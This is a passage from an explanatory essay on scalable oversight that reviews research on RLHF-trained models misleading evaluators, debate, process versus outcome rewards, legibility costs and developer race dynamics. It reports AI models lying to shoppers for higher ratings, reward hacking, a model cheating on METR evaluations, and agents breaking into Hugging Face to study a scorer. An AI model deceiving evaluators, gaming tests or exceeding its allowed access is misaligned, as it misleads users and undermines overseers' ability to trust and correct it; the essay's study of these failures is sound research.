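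Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious faults in the training. The code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it didn't give the reward models the stories at all. The language model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model could reward it only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues trained the language model with the original code, it chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time.

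They then repeated the training with a newer language model, the general reward model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

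Wen's results are therefore poor evidence that normal training makes models misleading. The finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers still holds, because the faults were in how the models were trained, not in how people judged their answers. But the experiment mainly shows what happens when evaluators cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and training rewards whatever sounds best. The SmartVault's raters are in a similar position, except that the predictor there has the right answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead, but dispute how often ordinary training produces misleading models.

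Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a kind of classifier that researchers have used to elicit latent knowledge. The probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. This is discouraging, but a probe can only detect errors that are represented inside the model, and the errors in these programs may not have been.

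### Judging after seeing the consequences

A person who rates advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how well it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a model to simulate what happens after the user acts on the advice, and shows evaluators the simulated result before they rate the advice.

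In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a product with a particular feature. Only the chatbot can see which products have it. Buying a product without the feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8.

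Suppose that the shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and no product has it. With invented ratings out of 5, the two ways of training would compare like this:

| What the chatbot says | What the shopper does | True score | Immediate rating | Rating after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None of these is 8K" | Buys nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "Option A is 8K" | Buys option A | −1 | 5 | 1 |

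Training favours lying if it uses the immediate rating and telling the truth if it uses the later one. The simulation can contain mistakes, but the chatbot cannot make a bad television look better in it by praising the television.

Liang and colleagues trained small language models in this way for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses, using a larger model as both simulator and evaluator. Satisfaction rose during training with immediate ratings while the true score fell, but both rose during training with hindsight. The models trained with hindsight on shopping also did better on unrelated tests of invented facts and flattery.

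They then asked 200 people to shop with the help of the trained chatbots:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how little immediate ratings can reveal. People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought.

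This is good evidence for training on predicted outcomes, at least when the predictions are reliable. It is also a problem for process-based training methods such as MONA, which asks an overseer to approve each step without seeing what it leads to. Liang and colleagues found that an AI can learn to exploit that kind of judgement. A MONA overseer could resist this by using an independent forecast, but might then approve a reward hack that is forecast to succeed.

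The shopping task leaves out what makes the SmartVault difficult. The simulation can reveal whether the television is 8K, but the vault's prediction contains only what the camera will show, so a staged picture would look just as good in hindsight. A stronger search could also exploit the simulator's mistakes. The chatbot's arguments cannot change the simulator's predictions, but training could still favour advice whose consequences the simulator predicts too optimistically. The shopping task has few such mistakes to find because it involves only three products and one important feature.

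Liang and colleagues also say that longer chains of cause and effect would need more adaptive simulations. A drug that causes harm after 15 years would pass any simulation that ended after 10.

### Cheating in evaluations in 2026

Researchers now face this problem outside experiments designed to produce it. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had difficulty scoring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tasks. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person takes on tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR did not consider the resulting figures robust.

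Suppose, for example, that a model passes 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers find cheating in 20 of the passes. The model scores 60 per cent if those 20 count as successes, 40 per cent if they count as failures, and 50 per cent if the reviewers leave those tasks out. Any cheating the reviewers missed would make all three figures too high.

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, METR reported that they seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

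In both cases people found at least some of the misconduct, which fits Christiano's view that checking is feasible. But the evaluators had to investigate how the results were produced, because they could not see this from the scores alone. Such an investigation is harder if nobody can follow the steps.

### Two advisers instead of one

Other AI systems could help evaluators. In a *debate*, two AIs argue for different answers and a human judge chooses between them. Proponents hope that each AI will expose the other's false claims, including ones the judge would have missed alone.

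*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories that the AIs could read but the judge could not. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The AIs debated over three rounds and could quote the story, and a simple tool marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

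| Help available to the judge | Human judges who were right | AI judges who were right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

In an earlier study, people who could read the stories answered 89 per cent of such hard questions correctly. The human judges in the debates came close to that without reading the stories, though Khan and colleagues thought readers would score above 89 per cent on the questions the team had selected.

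The researchers also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and choosing the one that a model rated most likely to convince the judge. In tests with AI judges, this made the consultant more harmful because it helped the wrong answer more than the right one. In debates, however, the judge chose correctly more often when the debaters were more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater defending the truth more than its opponent.

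This is the best evidence here that help can narrow the gap between an AI and its evaluator. It also suggests that a tool that explains its own plans, like the one Karnofsky proposed, would be safer with a rival to criticise it. But the debaters had an advantage because they had read the story, and they could prove many of their claims by quoting it. Quotations would help much less in a debate about whether a company should buy its largest competitor, since most of the evidence would be about events that had not happened yet.

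Judges' average accuracy on fixed questions is also weak evidence of how well they would withstand a search for their mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 12 per cent of bad plans and its mistakes are independent. An AI that proposes ten different bad plans has a 72 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. The debaters might get better at catching bad plans as the search gets stronger, but this experiment did not test that, because its questions had known answers and were not selected to defeat the judges.

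### Hiding a false step in a long argument

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a weakness of debate, the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can support a false conclusion with a long argument in which one step is wrong but nobody, including the debater, can tell which.

Suppose the argument has 100 steps and each looks 99 per cent certain. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so some step must be mistaken, but a step picked at random has only a 1 per cent chance of being the mistaken one. The judge hears a detailed argument and an opponent who insists it is wrong but cannot say where. A judge who always sided with such an opponent would also reject every long argument that was correct.

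The judge could notice that small doubts add up. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent. But an honest argument of the same length would look just as doubtful, so the judge still couldn't tell whether this one was honest.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and the debate then examines those claims. The estimator only needs to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it does not have to find the single false step. In the example, an estimator that gave every step a probability of 99 per cent would be right to doubt the conclusion, even though it found nothing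 wrong with any particular step.

An honest debater can provably win under this protocol without needing far more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes stability, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Some plans probably fail this condition. For example, if a business strategy works only when 100 independent events all go as predicted, it has a 37 per cent chance of success when each event is 99 per cent likely, and a 90 per cent chance when each is 99.9 per cent likely. To judge such a plan, the judge would need very precise estimates of what competitors and governments will do, and nobody has those.

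### Overseeing much stronger systems

The value of assistance may depend on how much stronger the AI is than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a contest and gave the players ratings like those in chess. In this system, the weaker of two players with ratings A and B wins with probability

> 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

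where B is the stronger player's rating. A player who is 400 points weaker wins about 9 per cent of the time. An overseer may do better than its general ability would suggest if the rules favour it, as debate is meant to do.

Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, finding hidden flaws in code, and a war game. Overseers generally did worse as the system they faced became stronger. They did better in debate than in the other games, so success in debate may not carry over to other kinds of oversight.

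Another option is a chain of overseers, in which people check a slightly stronger AI and, once they trust it, use it to help check the next. Smaller steps are easier, but people need more of them, and a failure at any step can make the later checks unreliable. If ten small steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all ten succeed about 60 per cent of the time. With three larger steps that each succeed 80 per cent of the time, the figure is about 51 per cent.

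Christiano replied to Alfour that the supervisor can improve along with the planner, which would keep the difference in ability small. These results show why that matters so much, but the researchers chose the differences themselves, so they did not test whether the supervisor would keep up.

### Learning chess from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn to understand work that they could not follow at first. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new chess ideas inside the game-playing program AlphaZero. They searched its internal activations for patterns that influenced its play, then kept the ones that they could teach to another network and that seemed to be missing from human games.

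Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, then tried again with new positions, and all four improved. They learned from examples, which suggests that people may be able to use a machine's idea even when nobody has put it into words.

This supports the hope that people might learn to understand plans they can't follow at first. But the study involved only four people, all of whom had spent most of their lives on chess. The researchers had also set aside ideas that they could not teach to another network, so the result is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

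Teaching is also much easier in chess than it would be for most plans. The rules are exact, the whole position is visible, and AlphaZero had already proved its strength by winning games. If a grandmaster misunderstood an idea, another position could reveal the mistake within minutes. A government trying to learn an AI's method of preventing wars could not test its understanding on thousands of wars. The AI might also have an incentive to mislead the government, which AlphaZero did not have when teaching grandmasters.

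### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can trust an argument they don't understand if a computer has checked it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

A person who cannot follow a Lean proof can still rely on the check, however long or strange the proof is. Unlike the reward models, a checker with no exploitable faults does not become easier to fool when a system searches harder for proofs. The checker would also reject the obfuscated argument with one false step, because it checks all 100 steps.

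People must still check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether every number of a certain kind has some property, but the Lean definition accidentally describes a kind of number that does not exist. The statement is then true because there are no exceptions, and the AI can prove it in a few lines. The checker will accept the proof, but the mathematician will have learned nothing about the original question. Experts can usually catch this by reading the definitions, which may be much shorter than the proof.

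No comparably short statement about a plan in the open world covers everything people care about. Even the drug pump's proof held only for patients who matched the equation. For the imaginary cancer company, someone would have to define an unacceptable amount of political influence and predict how regulators, rivals and voters would respond to each purchase. A proof checker could not verify that the definition or the predictions were right.

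## What is lost by using only plans people can follow

A company that cannot check a plan can refuse to use it, but the plan will still be tempting if the alternatives people can follow perform much worse. Byrnes expects the difference in performance to be very large for the AI systems that matter most. Barak and Edelman expect it to be small for plans that reach years ahead, because they think the world is too unpredictable for such plans to work well. Researchers have measured parts of this difference, mostly in mathematics.

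### How to measure the cost

A fair test gives two systems the same task and the same amount of computing, and requires only one of them to work in a way people can follow. If S is the score a system gets and c is the computing it uses, then:

> Cost = S(unrestricted, c) − S(restricted, c)

One can also ask how much more computing the restricted system needs to catch up. With invented scores:

| Computing used | Unrestricted system | Restricted system |
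|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 80% | 74% |
| 2 units | 83% | 77% |
| 4 units | 85% | 80% |

With 1 unit of computing, the restricted system does 6 percentage points worse than the unrestricted one. It needs four times as much computing as the unrestricted system to reach 80 per cent. ARC was hoping for a factor barely above 1.

A perfect search over all plans does at least as well as one over only some of them, so in principle limiting the search to plans people can follow can't improve the result. But real searches look at a small share of the options and rely on imperfect scores, so the limit can help if it keeps the search away from bad options or makes mistakes easier to spot.

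The score also has to be trustworthy. If the unrestricted system has learned to fool whoever scores it, the comparison will overstate what people lose by refusing its plans. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers know the right answers.

### School mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of training on grade-school word problems. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters that wrote out its reasoning before giving a number. They counted wrong final answers, and they also had people check 200 solutions with right answers from each of the main models for faulty steps.

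| How the model learned | Wrong final answers | Right answers that contain a faulty step | Solutions right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% | 73% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% | 81% |
| Reward from a model that predicts whether the final answer will be right | 13.8% | 5.5% | 81% |
| Imitation, then reward from a model of human judgements of each step | 12.9% | 3.8% | 84% |

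In every row, a reward model also helped choose the final solution from 96 attempts. The last column follows from the other two. For example, in the top row, (1 − 0.166) × (1 − 0.124) is about 0.73.

The methods differ little in their final answers but more in their reasoning, though the raters often disagreed about what was a fault. In the top row, 2.1 per cent of solutions counted as faulty if both raters had to find a mistake, and 22.8 per cent if one was enough.

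Training on steps did not reduce accuracy on this task, but it required more human labour. The model in the top row was given five worked examples, whereas the models that imitated people were trained on human solutions to about 7,000 problems. To train the model that judged steps, people also had to find the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

The model in the third row made surprisingly few faulty steps, given that its reward came ultimately from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model's predictions agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. They warned that this might be specific to their set of problems.

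They also let their best model decline questions. When it could skip 30 per cent of them, its final-answer error fell from 12.7 to 2.7 per cent. An AI that refused to act without a plan people could follow would likewise leave some tasks undone.

### Harder problems and a stronger search

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, found a clear advantage for judging steps. The researchers used competition problems and models based on GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as good, bad or unclear. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another only on whether final answers were right.

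The step judge scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.99 for every step scores about 0.90. If one of those probabilities drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.27, so a single doubtful step can give a solution a low score even when the other steps look correct.

Each reward model then picked one solution per problem from up to 1,860 attempts. The model that judged each step picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for the model that judged only the outcome. On more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 attempts per question to choose from, the figures were 72.9 and 63.8 per cent.

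The step judge's lead grew as it had more attempts to choose from. Gao and colleagues had found that a stronger search can do worse when it exploits an evaluator's mistakes, so this result gave some hope that checking steps would make an evaluator harder to fool.

The two training sets were very different, however. The outcome judge's had about ten times as many solutions, while the step judge's labels came mainly from wrong solutions that an earlier version of that judge had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of judge learned from the same solutions, and the large step judge supplied the labels instead of people. The step judge still did better, partly because the outcome judge had learned to give full marks to solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

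This experiment compared two ways of choosing among solutions. The model that wrote the solutions never trained on either judge's scores, so it could not have learned to fool the judges.

### Why outcome rewards then did so well

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that had learned to reason through outcome rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that an early version, R1-Zero, solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition at the first attempt when training began, and 77.9 per cent by the end. The developers did not constrain how it reasoned, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit it.

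They had also tried rewarding individual steps and given up, partly because of the reward hacking that had led them to avoid learned judges in general. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct, since automatic labels might be poor and people could not label enough steps. Retraining the judge also required more computing.

This is consistent with the earlier result. Lightman's step judge ranked finished answers, and the DeepSeek team agreed that step judges are good at that. They objected to the extra computation a step judge needs and to its weaknesses in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model trains on the judge's scores.

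The amount of training matters too. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers (10,400 rounds of 512 each), and a computer could check every final result. Lightman's labellers covered 75,000 solutions of about 11 steps each. At that rate, labelling R1-Zero's answers would have taken some 57 million labels, and probably more, because its answers could run to tens of thousands of words.

Long answers also make the idea of a correct step less useful. Both earlier teams labelled a solution only up to its first mistake. But R1-Zero learned to go back and correct its mistakes, and by the end of training it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often as at the start. A wrong turn that the model later corrects may be a good part of solving a hard problem, but a judge that marks the solution as wrong from that point on would discourage it.

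So DeepSeek used outcome training partly for practical reasons. Its account doesn't show how much performance step rewards would sacrifice, because it gives no scores for an otherwise identical model trained with them. The developers say their failure with step rewards does not show that such rewards can't work. They also found outcome rewards much less dependable where no exact check exists. When they used a learned model of helpfulness to reward answers, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, so they used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps.

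### Step rewards in 2026

Researchers still use step rewards, but many no longer ask people for the labels. One method, Math-Shepherd, has a model continue from a given step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step might score 0.75. This saves a great deal of labour, but the training is still based on outcomes, so a step that nobody understands will score well as long as it tends to lead to the right answer.

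The same thing happens with AI agents that act on computers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate this from how the task eventually turned out. Estimating from outcomes is at the unsafe end of the MONA team's range of ways to decide on approval.

Judges trained on human labels have also had trouble. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step judges typically fail on problems harder than those in the two collections that Uesato's and Lightman's teams used. Language models simply told to criticise each step did better.

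Two proposals from 2026 replace human opinion with exact checks. *LeanPRM* uses labels from proof checking in Lean to train a judge that reads proofs in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses no learned judge, on the grounds that a model can game one. Instead, it declares what each kind of step takes in and must produce, and ordinary software checks that the step complies. If a step must return a date, for example, the software can reject anything that is not a date, but it may accept the wrong date.

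These methods could make step rewards cheaper and harder to cheat. However, they reward steps for being correct, even if people cannot follow them. Uesato's raters had to understand a solution to mark it, so the training favoured reasoning that people could understand. Lean can check a step without anyone understanding it. Developers who adopt these checks may gain the accuracy that DeepSeek could not get from step rewards, but lose the comprehensibility that made supporters of process-based training want step rewards.

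### What readable solutions cost

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured comprehensibility more directly. They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to grade-school problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model often got wrong.

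The researchers then tried to keep the solutions readable by training the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover gets instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.

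Each new verifier trained on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, so it was harder to fool. Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably. By the end, people could judge them as well as they could judge the model's solutions before any of this training, and the model solved many more problems than it had then. But it solved fewer than the model trained only to get right answers, a difference the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

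This is a real loss of performance on problems that schoolchildren can do, but it may be larger than necessary, because Kirchner and colleagues used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggest letting one model work without having to be clear and training another to turn the result into a clear argument. Similarly, a mathematician who works in rough notes and then writes a clear proof loses little by having to be understood. This approach would satisfy someone who wants to understand the plan that people carry out, but not someone who worries about what happens in the first model's working.

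Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing. It became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover did well but its solutions were hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poor settings as the cause. The result still makes sense, because training with an equally capable verifier puts little pressure on the prover to produce solutions that less capable readers can follow. A supervisor that improves along with the planner, as Christiano hopes, might therefore keep plans honest but still leave them hard for people to read.

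DeepSeek gave up a little performance for a limited kind of readability. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese within a single answer, so for the finished model, R1, the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a smaller model, the mixing got steadily worse during training without this reward. Adding the reward kept the language consistent and hardly changed scores in mathematics, but slightly lowered scores in programming.

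That is a small price, but for a small thing. A model could earn the full language reward with fluent English that made no sense. R1 also began from thousands of examples of reasoning written in a natural, conversational style, which makes its scores a rough guide to what more thorough readability costs:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| American mathematics competition | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 78.8% |
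| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Programming problems | 50.0% | 65.9% |

The more readable model did better on some tests and worse on others. It had also gone through extra stages of training on other data, which may explain its gains in programming and could have offset a loss from readability. The table does at least show that developers can make a model easier to read and still have one of the strongest models of its time.

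### Chips that their designers cannot explain

The clearest example of a plan search finding useful designs that people do not understand comes from electronics. Wireless chips contain tiny metal structures, such as antennas, filters and splitters, that guide high-frequency signals. Engineers usually start from a familiar template and adjust its dimensions, which can require years of expertise. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (*Nature Communications*, December 2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues let a computer choose the shapes.

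The method used by the team at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras has the same parts as the SmartVault. The predictor is a neural network that forecasts how a structure will behave electrically, including how much of a signal entering at one connection will come out at another. The evaluator compares this forecast with what the engineer wants. The plan search is an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a set of designs, keeps the best and repeats. The search needs a fast predictor because it has to assess a great many designs, and a full physical simulation of each would be slow.

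Engineers who keep to templates exclude most possible designs. A template with five dimensions, each of which can take 20 values, allows 3.2 million designs. If the computer may instead fill each square of a 16-by-16 grid with metal or leave it empty, there are 2²⁵⁶ designs, or about 10⁷⁷. Almost all of them are useless, but some of the good ones will look unlike anything an engineer would draw.

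The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Kaushik Sengupta, who led research on AI chip design, as saying of the results, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." According to Wireless Design Online (2025), the designs were often much better than the best standard chips, and the method could produce circuits that use less energy or work over a much wider range of frequencies. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the AI takes hours to design a chip, while people take weeks.

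The team did not have to trust the predictor, because they manufactured a handful of the designs and found that they worked. An engineer can measure whether a chip carries the signal as intended without knowing why its shape works. But a handful of successes is weak evidence of how often such designs fail, since researchers normally manufacture the designs they think most promising. To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to build a random sample of the search's proposals and count the ones that missed their targets. Until someone does this, it is unclear how much of the search's apparent advantage would remain after accounting for the failures.

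It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from giving up comprehensible shapes. The usual comparison is between a computer searching freely and people working from templates, so both the searcher and the allowed shapes differ. A computer searching only among templates would also be much faster than people, and might find better templates than they do. The performance lost by using only templates is the difference between the results of that search and those of a free search with the same predictor and the same amount of computing.

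Others find the free search attractive enough to invest in it. In August 2025, Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million programme, funded jointly by government and industry, in which Sengupta's team would work on automating chip design.

### Which tasks have a large cost

Little seems to be lost when people already know good ways of doing the task. In school mathematics, for example, requiring models to reason in steps people accept even helped. Little is lost, too, by keeping a model's language consistent. But the legibility tax shows that something can be lost even on an easy task when the model must explain itself in the same text it uses to think.

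Much more is probably lost when the best solutions are far from anything people would try, as with the chips or AlphaGo's move 37. The loss may also be large in difficult mathematics, given how well outcome rewards worked for DeepSeek, although people can still be able to read a proof when they can't understand how it was found.

In these cases people can also check the result fairly easily, by measuring the chip, finishing the game or checking the answer. Evidence of a large loss tends to come from such tasks because a developer needs a reliable score both to train or search this hard and to show that the strange solution is better. So where the evidence of a large loss is best, people can often accept a plan they don't understand. ARC's dilemma is worst where people can't check the result, and evidence about the size of the loss is lacking there.

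### Why nobody has measured it for long-range plans

It would be hard to measure what a company loses by following only strategies its board can understand. Researchers would need AI systems that can produce successful ten-year strategies beyond the board's understanding, and no system has a record of doing so. If half of the companies with comprehensible strategies succeeded and 60 per cent of the others did, the researchers would need nearly 400 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would also have to wait ten years for the results, and by then the AI systems in the study would be out of date.

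Strategy games offer a quicker test. Researchers can run the same game hundreds of times, with one AI free to make any move and another restricted to moves that a human adviser can justify. The difference in their results would measure how much the restriction hurts performance in that game. It would not settle how much foresight helps in business or politics, where the rules change and rivals can act in ways no designer programmed. Barak and Edelman disagree with their critics about how much foresight helps in those settings.

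Even in a ten-year trial with enough companies, somebody would have to judge the results. Profits are easy to count, but a strategy that nobody understands might have raised them by hiding debts, or by weakening the regulators who would have objected. If the researchers missed this, they would record the damage as a gain and overestimate how much companies lose by using only strategies people can understand.

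## Would developers hold back?

In a 2018 interview, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or turn it down because they don't understand it. If they always turn such designs down, they give up much of what their AI could do for them.

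Approving one such design isn't necessarily reckless, because the owners will notice if the accelerator doesn't work. But a company that repeatedly approves designs it doesn't understand, and keeps the AI systems whose designs worked, is selecting those systems by their results. This is a slow and very expensive form of outcome-based training.

A company that refuses also has to compete with rivals that accept. Christiano said that competition was in some sense the only reason there was a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, cautious people could keep what they had and take their time, but in practice whoever develops technology faster gets a larger share of the world's resources. But he added that most people want to be richer next year whatever their neighbours do, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even without rivals. He guessed that without competition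 the problem would be perhaps a third as large.

### Why a company would turn a tool into an agent

The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that companies will not settle for AI that only advises people. An AI that acts by itself has an advantage wherever speed or volume matters. If a reviewer needs two minutes to approve a decision, she can approve 240 in an eight-hour day. An AI that makes 100,000 decisions a day would then need more than 400 reviewers, and a competitor that let its AI act without approval would save their salaries.

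Gwern also thinks agents will learn more than other AIs, because they can choose what to read, which experiment to run, how long to think and what software to use, while other AIs have to take the data they get. These choices are actions, and a developer can train an AI to make them well with the same methods that teach it to act in the world. Even a company that only wanted good predictions would then have a reason to build an agent. Bengio's Scientist AI would suggest experiments for people to run, which could put it at a disadvantage if a rival let its AI run them.

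Gwern's argument gives a reason to expect an advantage but no estimate of its size. A small advantage might not be worth much risk.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, considers AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and know enough about the world to understand how power would help them. If such systems become feasible, Carlsmith thought there was an 80 per cent chance of strong incentives to build them. Many valuable tasks require planning, and planners may be the cheapest systems to develop. As systems become more sophisticated, planning might also emerge without developers intending it.

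Carlsmith gives several reasons why a developer might deploy a system that could cause a catastrophe, even though nobody profits from one. The system may behave well in tests, and it could bring its developer a great deal of money or power. The developer would keep the profits but share the risk with everyone else. The developer may also fear that a rival will deploy first, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will be careless.

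### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how careful developers could end up taking a risk that both would rather avoid. Each of two developers can deploy an AI that chooses incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences, or hold back. If both hold back, each ends up with 100. A developer that deploys alone gains 30 and costs its rival 20. If both deploy, these gains and losses cancel. Each deployment also costs each developer x, the expected loss from a catastrophe. One developer's results are then:

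| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 100 | 80 − x |
| Deploy | 130 − x | 100 − 2x |

Suppose x is 10. If its rival holds back, a developer gets 120 by deploying and 100 by holding back. If the rival deploys, the developer gets 80 by deploying and 70 by holding back. Deploying is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice, so both deploy and get 80 each, although they would have got 100 each if both had held back.

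In general, deploying gains a developer 30 − x if its rival holds back and 20 − x if its rival deploys. The outcome therefore depends on x:

| Expected loss from each deployment | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | Both deploy |
| Between 20 and 30 | One deploys and the other holds back |
| Above 30 | Both hold back |

In the middle range, each would like to be the one that deploys, so they might race to commit themselves first. Mutual restraint is stable only when x exceeds 30. But it gives the two developers the highest combined total as soon as x exceeds 5, because a lone deployment adds 10 to that total and takes away 2x. Anywhere between 5 and 30, they would do better with a binding agreement than by deciding separately. (x counts only what the developers would lose. Everyone else bears the risk too, and has no move in the game.)

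The gain of 30 stands for the performance a developer gives up by holding back. If it were only 5, mutual restraint would be stable once x exceeded 5.

Real developers face each other repeatedly, which makes restraint easier. Suppose x is 10 and each developer holds back until the other deploys, then deploys in every later round. Breaking the arrangement gains 20 once and loses 20 in each later round, so keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 50 per cent. This works only if each developer can see what the other is doing. It also fails if a developer thinks its next system will put it permanently ahead, because that developer will not care about later rounds. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) made a similar point about Anthropic. He did not expect its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to announce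 a mostly fake pause unless superintelligence was only months away, since otherwise the company would lose trust for very little gain.

A developer may also deploy because it thinks it is safer than its rivals. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's explanation that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. Another commenter on the same post gave an illustrative example in which things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if your company moves quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. In that case, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

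That reasoning is sound for a company that has judged itself correctly. But two rivals can each believe that they are the 80 per cent company and the other is the 60 per cent one. Both will then race, even though at most one of them is right.

### The most optimistic developer

The game assumes that everyone agrees about x, but real developers will judge the same danger differently, and the one that judges it smallest is the most likely to deploy.

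Suppose ten developers each have an unsafe system and an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. With five developers it would be 41 per cent, and with twenty it would be 88 per cent. The risk grows with the number of developers, even though each is just as careful as before. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

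The judgements will not be fully independent, because developers read the same research and use many of the same tests. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance that anyone deployed would stay at 10 per cent, but if one deployed, all ten would.

A second opinion could greatly reduce this risk. If each system also had to pass an outside assessor with an independent 10 per cent chance of error, each developer's chance of deploying an unsafe system would fall to 1 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the ten did so would fall to just under 10 per cent. This works only if the assessor is independent, because one that the developer chooses, pays and supplies with evidence may well make the same mistakes.

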